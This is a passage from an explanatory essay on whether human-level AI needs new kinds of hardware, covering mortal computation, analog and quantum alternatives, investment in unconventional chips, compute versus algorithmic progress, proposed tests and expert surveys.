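But the hardware lottery does not show that a better combination of hardware and ideas exists. It explains why a good idea might fail, although bad ideas fail too. It also understates how versatile GPUs are, since they have run image recognizers, game players, protein models and language models with quite different designs. Lavdevant and colleagues point out that a leading AI chip costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more to develop, so companies rarely try radical designs.

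### Programs that die with their machine

In a 2022 paper on a learning method called the forward-forward algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, proposed tying a program as closely as possible to the device it runs on. He called this mortal computation.

Today's programs are immortal in the sense that if a chip breaks, its owner can load the same weights onto another suitable chip and get the same behavior. This works only if every chip does exactly what its specification requires, which takes precise manufacturing and enough energy to suppress noise. Hinton suggested giving up that guarantee and making cheap devices that all differ slightly. Each device would learn to use its own peculiarities, so its weights would be useless on any other device.

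Such a device needs a suitable way to learn. The standard method, backpropagation, works backward through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error. This requires an accurate description of what every part did. In Hinton's alternative, the network processes real and fake examples, and each layer adjusts its own weights to become more active for the real ones and less active for the fake ones. This method doesn't require an exact description of the layer.

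The only way to transfer what a mortal machine has learned is to train another machine to give similar answers. This is slow, and it gives up one of the main economic advantages of digital AI, which is that a company can train a model once and run a million copies. Digital copies can also learn separately and then combine their changes, which mortal machines can't do. Hinton himself cited this ability in 2023 when he said that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence. Mortal computation could still make sense for a small device that has to run for years on very little power.

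### What a digital chip can imitate

A digital computer can simulate all of these machines if their behavior follows known physical laws. It can imitate the noise of an analog chip with random numbers and calculate the movement of oscillators in small steps. Un-0 is an example, since it has so far existed only as a simulation. A future oscillator chip running the same model may be faster and use less energy, but it will not be able to do anything the GPU could not.

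Simulating a quantum computer on digital hardware can be impractical. A general simulation of 50 qubits must track about 10^15 numbers. At 8 bytes each, they would fill the memory of about 31,000 Rubin GPUs, and each additional qubit would double the memory needed. A large quantum computer could therefore solve some problems that no digital computer could solve in practice. For the other alternatives, projected savings range from a factor of a few to a factor of ten billion, and the largest projections are calculations for machines that do not exist.

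GPUs may be able to achieve some of the savings that seem specific to brain-like hardware. Katti and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal by Izhikevich to imitate transformers with spikes and look-up tables, using a ten-thousandth of the computing resources. Digital chips can also use look-up tables, so they might gain much of this benefit if the method works.

The reply implies that efficient hardware can help only with the skeptics' physical and economic claims. It could make a machine affordable, or light enough for a robot to carry. People who think digital machines lack something essential would need hardware that no program can imitate, and none of these devices is known to be of that kind.

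### Who is paying for the alternatives?

By December 2026, no neuromorphic, analog, optical, thermodynamic, quantum or living-neuron machine had publicly run a model as capable as the leading ones. The largest models in the experiments above have 8 billion weights, and in the analog case digital hardware did part of the computation. DeBole and colleagues worked out how to arrange a model with 120 billion weights on 440 NorthPole cards, but did not report running it. Leading models are thought to have a trillion weights or more.

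Investors are now funding alternative hardware, mostly because of AI's demand for electricity. Unconventional AI raised $475 million in December 2025 at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Its founder, Naveen Rao, had already sold an AI chip company to Intel and a software company to Databricks. The Algemeiner's *Unconventional AI Buys Israeli Chip Startup NeuReality to Speed Product Development* (2026) lists Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and Jeff Bezos among Unconventional AI's backers. The company agreed to buy NeuReality in October 2026.

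Other investors are backing less radical changes. Volantis wants to use light to improve memory for AI chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Volantis raises $88M for a photonic memory layer built for AI inference*). Its lasers are made of gallium arsenide, which is also a semiconductor. Intel, IBM and Microsoft pay for their own research, and a Beijing science foundation helped fund the experiment with 16 analog chips.

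These sums are small by the industry's standards. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, so the $475 million that Unconventional AI raised would pay for about an eightieth of one.

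## What evidence would show that new hardware is needed?

No alternative hardware has run a model as capable as the leading ones, so nobody can settle the dispute by comparing the two kinds of hardware directly. Most of the evidence comes from what programs on ordinary chips can and cannot do, and it is hard to tell how much of a success or failure is due to the chips.

### Chips, programs and data improve together

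*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists several reasons why progress in AI might stall. More computing power could become too expensive, or companies might be unable to build chips and data centres fast enough. Suitable training data could run short, or the present way of training large models could reach its limit. These causes would be hard to tell apart from outside, because in each case new models would be hardly better than the last. Only the first two, which limit computing power, would be a reason to look for a different kind of chip.

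A breakthrough is just as ambiguous, because it could come from more computation or better algorithms. The computation used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year, or a hundredfold in just under three years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that better algorithms have added a further two- to sixfold gain each year. That compounds to roughly 7-fold to 170-fold over the same period, so algorithms may have contributed much less than the extra computation or somewhat more.

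It may not be possible to divide the credit for AI progress between better algorithms and more computing power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to predict text moderately well, and 29 times as much to predict it better. The transformer's advantage therefore depends on how much computing power its developers have.

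Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results a long way, from their own models of at most 29 million weights to the models of 2023. They attribute 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured in orders of magnitude, to two changes: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes improve efficiency more at larger scales.

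Someone who tested only LSTMs in 2017 would have found that extra computation improved them only a little, and might have concluded that AI needed better chips, when a better program turned out to be enough.

### Changing the definition

Either side can also avoid being proved wrong by changing what counts as human-level. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2022) distinguishes four meanings of AGI in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*. The first is a machine that passes exams and a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person. The second is a machine that works as well as an above-average employee in many industries, and the third is the large-scale use of such machines. The fourth also includes consciousness or superintelligence.

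A skeptic can respond to each machine success by adopting a more demanding definition of intelligence. Barak calls passing an IQ test or even a Turing test more of a "parlor trick" than intelligence, and recalls that early researchers expected a champion chess program to be generally intelligent. They were wrong, so it was reasonable to stop treating chess as proof. But if a skeptic revises the definition after every success, no result could show that the skeptic is wrong.

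For *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), IEEE Spectrum asked Rodney Brooks when computers would be as capable as the brain. He answered a different question, saying it would take well over 100 years to build machines recognizably as intelligent "and as conscious" as humans. A machine could do every human job and still not meet his standard, because there is no agreed test for consciousness.

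Optimists can loosen the definition of AGI. Huang's claim that AGI has arrived for certain tasks cannot be refuted as long as he can choose the tasks. Optimists can also respond to any failure by saying that the next model will succeed.

"New hardware" is also ambiguous, because it could mean a new chip architecture or a replacement for CMOS. If the NorthPole chip, which uses ordinary CMOS transistors, led to a human-level machine, a skeptic could say that the GPU had failed, and an opponent could say that CMOS had succeeded. Both would be right, so they would need to agree beforehand which meaning they were arguing about.

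### Six possible tests

The following tests would be harder to explain away, especially if both sides accepted the terms in advance.

| Test | What a hardware skeptic expects | What an opponent expects | Where it stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof that some human ability needs more operations than chips can supply | Someone will find one | Nobody will, because cheaper methods exist | One disputed proof of a related claim |
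| A much narrower estimate of the brain's computation | 10^21 FLOP/s or more | Around 10^15 FLOP/s | Estimates still differ by many orders of magnitude |
| Chip performance per dollar | It goes flat within a few years | It keeps rising, or better programs make up for it | Rising 49 percent a year |
| One ability, measured while computing power rises a hundredfold | It stays flat, or rises too slowly to be affordable | It rises steadily, or jumps when training improves | No agreed ability and no long series of measurements |
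| The same learning method on two kinds of hardware at equal cost | The new hardware learns much more | The difference is small, or the GPU wins | Not done with a leading model |
| A machine on ordinary chips that matches people on an agreed list of tasks | It never happens, or costs too much | It happens | Not yet, and there is no agreed list |

### A proof, a measurement and a price

*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* comes closest to a proof. According to its abstract, creating a system with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the computation required grows too fast to be feasible.

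*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) replies that the theorem concerns the worst case in a very broad class of things a machine might have to learn. Human behavior is one particular case, and it may have patterns that make it much easier to learn. Similarly, no compression program can shrink every possible file, but many shrink English text very well. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for learning programs finding some patterns more easily than others.

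Even a sound proof of this kind would give no reason to switch to new hardware. If the computation grew impossibly fast, a chip a thousand times as efficient would soon be inadequate too.

A more useful proof would state how many operations a task requires. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026 show that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size, but people cannot compute the permanent of a large matrix either. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to imitate a brain, no one can prove that a human ability needs 10^21 FLOP/s, because the imitation would be a counterexample.

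A better estimate of how much computation the brain performs would therefore be valuable, but progress has been slow. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still relies on Carlsmith's 2020 figure of 10^15 FLOP/s.

*Physical Foundation Models* (2026) bases its case for a much larger machine on memory instead of speed. The brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, and its neurons are more complex than artificial ones, so human-level intelligence might require a model with 10^15 weights, or perhaps even 10^18 or 10^21. The paper proposes building such models permanently into hardware but leaves open whether they are necessary. At 4 bits per weight, about 1,700 Rubin GPUs could hold 10^15 weights. A model with 10^18 weights would take 1.7 million GPUs, and one with 10^21 would take 1.7 billion, so only the largest is plainly out of reach.

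A low estimate of the brain's computation would be stronger evidence against the skeptics than a high estimate would be for them. If neuroscientists showed that 10^15 FLOP/s and a modest amount of memory were enough to do what a brain does, the skeptics' physical claim would be false. Even if the brain turned out to perform 10^21 FLOP/s, a machine might need far less to do the same things.

The price of computation is the easiest of these things to measure, but a short period of flat prices is weak evidence that new hardware is needed. The last such period ended as soon as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. NVIDIA's last two generations arrived about two years apart, so a fair test should cover at least four years. Dettmers expects the remaining gains to run out in 2026 or 2027, so the end of this decade would be a reasonable time to judge.

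How much a lasting plateau would matter depends on how much computation a human-level machine needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated the hourly cost at various chip prices and computing requirements. If a dollar bought ten times as much computation as in 2023, a machine that needed 10^17 FLOP/s would cost about $30 an hour. The same $30 would pay for 10^18 FLOP/s at a hundred times the 2023 level and 10^19 at a thousand times. Chips that improve by 49 percent a year take almost six years to do the same work at a tenth of the cost. If they stopped improving now, a machine that needed 10^19 FLOP/s would remain too expensive for ordinary work, but one that needed 10^16 would not.

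### How to tell a flat curve from a slow one

Researchers could choose an ability that machines lack and measure how it improves as computing power grows. Barak gives an example of slow improvement. On one group of tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, scores rose about 4 points out of 100 for each tenfold increase in a model's number of weights. Barak assumes that training data should grow in step with the model, so a model ten times as large takes a hundred times as much computation to train. A hundredfold increase in computing power would then raise the score by only about 4 points.

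Such a small rise is easy to miss. On a test of 400 questions where models score around 20 percent, luck alone typically moves a score by 2 points. Models also differ in their training data and methods. Suppose that all these differences together typically amount to 3 points, and that the models are spread evenly over the range of computing power on a logarithmic scale. The number of models needed to detect the rise is then roughly

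number of models = 12 × (2.8 × typical difference ÷ total rise)².

The factor of 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none, which are the usual standards in statistics. Detecting a total rise of 4 points takes 12 × (2.8 × 3 ÷ 4)², or about 53 models. A rise of 8 points takes about 13 models, and a rise of 2 points takes about 212.

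A hundredfold increase in computing power is therefore too small to test for slow progress unless a great many models are available. With a ten-thousandfold increase, the same curve would rise 8 points, and 13 models would be enough. But that increase would take almost six years at the present fivefold annual growth, and developers would change their methods many times in that period.

Researchers could get an answer sooner by training a family of models of different sizes with the same method and kind of data. If this reduced the typical difference to 1 point, six models over a hundredfold range would be enough to detect a 4-point rise. However, the result would apply only to that method, and Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and transformers shows how much a different method can change the slope.

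The choice of score matters too. Barak points out that a model that is right 95 percent of the time may go wrong in a conversation of more than 20 steps. If steps fail independently and one mistake ruins the task, such a model completes 36 percent of 20-step tasks and 0.6 percent of 100-step tasks.

| Success at each step | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 13% |
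| 99% | 37% |

A plot of completed tasks alone would show almost no progress between the first two rows, although the model had halved its errors. Dettmers's strict definition of AGI allows no silly mistakes, so a test of it should count the errors at each step as well as the tasks completed.

If a machine performed no better with a hundred times as much computing power, it would probably be missing something else. That would weaken the argument that a shortage of computing power is the obstacle. It would support Brooks, who thinks the field needs different programs, or someone like Penrose, who thinks digital machines lack an essential physical process.

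Dettmers's argument better fits scores that rise slowly but steadily as computation increases. If each tenfold increase in computation added 2 points, raising a score from 60 to 80 would take ten billion times as much computation. No conventional chip could become efficient enough to make that affordable, so developers would need a better program or a radically different machine.

### One method on two machines

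The most direct way to separate the effects of hardware from those of programs is to run the same learning method on two kinds of hardware. Hooker's essay on the hardware lottery gives the example of capsule networks, image-recognition programs designed to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. A researcher who tried them only on GPUs might have dismissed a good idea.

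The switch from ordinary processors to GPUs is an example of new hardware making an old method practical. But GPUs are also made of CMOS transistors, so the example supports the case for a new hardware architecture more than the case for replacing the transistor.

A fair trial today would give both teams the same training data and the same total budget, including chips, electricity and engineers' time. If the new hardware produced an equally good model for a tenth of the cost, that would support the economic claim. To support the physical claim, it would have to produce an ability that GPUs did not approach even with a much larger budget.

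A trial of new hardware would need to include training. The published comparisons of Loihi 2 and NorthPole with GPUs mostly measured how efficiently those chips ran already trained models. *Physical Foundation Models* acknowledges that hardware able to run a model with 10^15 weights would go unused if nobody could afford to train the model.

Using the same method on both machines may be unfair to the new hardware, since researchers have spent years adapting their methods to GPUs. If each team could choose its own method, the trial would show which machine was the better purchase, but not whether the hardware or the method was responsible for the result. One solution would be to run the winning method on the losing hardware afterwards. Unconventional AI could do this easily with its oscillator model, which already runs on conventional chips.

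### An agreed list of tasks

The physical claim would be false if a machine built from ordinary chips could do every task on a list that skeptics had accepted as a test of human-level intelligence. Showing this would not require knowing how much computation a brain does. The economic claim would also be false if the machine cost no more than the people it could replace.

The list would be difficult to write. According to Barak, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was quoted in 1970 as predicting that a machine would soon be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. These tasks mix mental, social and physical abilities, and only some would be easy to grade. A modern list would need a separate section for physical work, because a machine with powerful chips could still fail there if it lacked good hands. It would also need to specify an acceptable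 error rate, a time limit and a price.

Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own jobs is a small version of such a test, and no model has passed it yet. But it covers the work of one research organization, and Epoch AI never proposed it as a test of chips.

Opponents of hardware skepticism should also say what would change their minds. Ray Kurzweil told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that by 2029 computers would match and then quickly exceed people in the areas where people were still better. If that year passes without such a machine, his forecast will have failed, though the chips may not be the reason. Opponents would make a stronger commitment by naming an amount of computation, such as 10^21 FLOP/s with ample memory, and agreeing that if many different programs repeatedly failed at that level, this would be evidence against present hardware.

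### What can expert opinion show?

Until someone carries out these tests, surveys can show what informed people expect, but they rarely cover chips. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the central disagreement in the field is arguably whether more computing power and data will be enough for existing model architectures to reach AGI. Some doubters also suspect that current systems could not invent an architecture that would reach it, but both doubts are about programs rather than chips.

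In the best-known survey, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76 percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Of the 475 people surveyed, 67 percent worked mainly in universities and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53 percent were in North America.

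The 76 percent figure, which people often cite as evidence that AI has reached a dead end, may represent far fewer than 475 people. Respondents could skip whole topics, and only 55 percent answered the questions about reasoning and 31 percent those about AI with a physical body. The survey also predates the results of 2026.

More importantly for hardware skeptics, the question was about AI approaches, not hardware. In another result, 61.8 percent of respondents said that at least half of a human-level reasoning system would have to be symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules and logic. This suggests that many of them thought symbolic AI was what was missing, and symbolic programs have run on ordinary processors since the 1950s. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, likewise objected to the models when he told reporters that merely scaling up language models would not produce human-level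 AI, according to Fortune (2025).

In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 27 percent of respondents agreed that existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI. AI safety researchers averaged 3.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while the other two groups averaged 2.40 and 2.29. The result of such a survey therefore depends heavily on who takes part.

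The answers IEEE Spectrum collected in 2017 cover hardware in more detail, but they come from a few well-known people, not a representative sample. The philosopher Nick Bostrom guessed that the cortex performs 10^16 or 10^18 operations a second. He expected machines to roughly match it before long, and found progress in algorithms harder to predict. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped invent the LSTM, said that computing became about ten times cheaper every five years, or 58 percent more computation per dollar each year. He expected cheap devices with the raw computing power of a brain "soon". His upper limit for all 10 billion human brains combined works out to 10^20 operations a second per brain.

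Ruchir Puri of IBM was less optimistic and mentioned the brain's small size and energy efficiency, but he was at least as concerned about empathy, ingenuity and other traits. The economist Robin Hanson expected computers as capable as brains within about a century if people learned to copy brains into computers, and in two to four centuries otherwise. He didn't attribute the delay to chips.

The median forecast for the question *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability* (2019), on the forecasting site Metaculus, was 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s in about September 2024 and 9.9 × 10^16 in a later snapshot with 127 forecasters. About 25 Rubin GPUs can supply the later figure at their rated 16-bit speed.

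The physicist Anthony Aguirre wrote the question to gather estimates. It assumes that by 2075 someone will have emulated a whole brain or built a machine that passes a strong Turing test or otherwise matches human intelligence. Forecasters therefore cannot answer that no such machine will exist by then, and the estimates may be lower than they would be if skeptics could give that answer.

The drop in the median between the two snapshots is small compared with the disagreement among forecasts. In the 2024 snapshot, the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 6.8 × 10^14 to 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a 63,000-fold range. The top of that range is about 3 percent of Colossus 2's rated speed, but the forecasters also gave a 5 percent chance to figures above 10^26 FLOP/s, nearly 70,000 times that speed.
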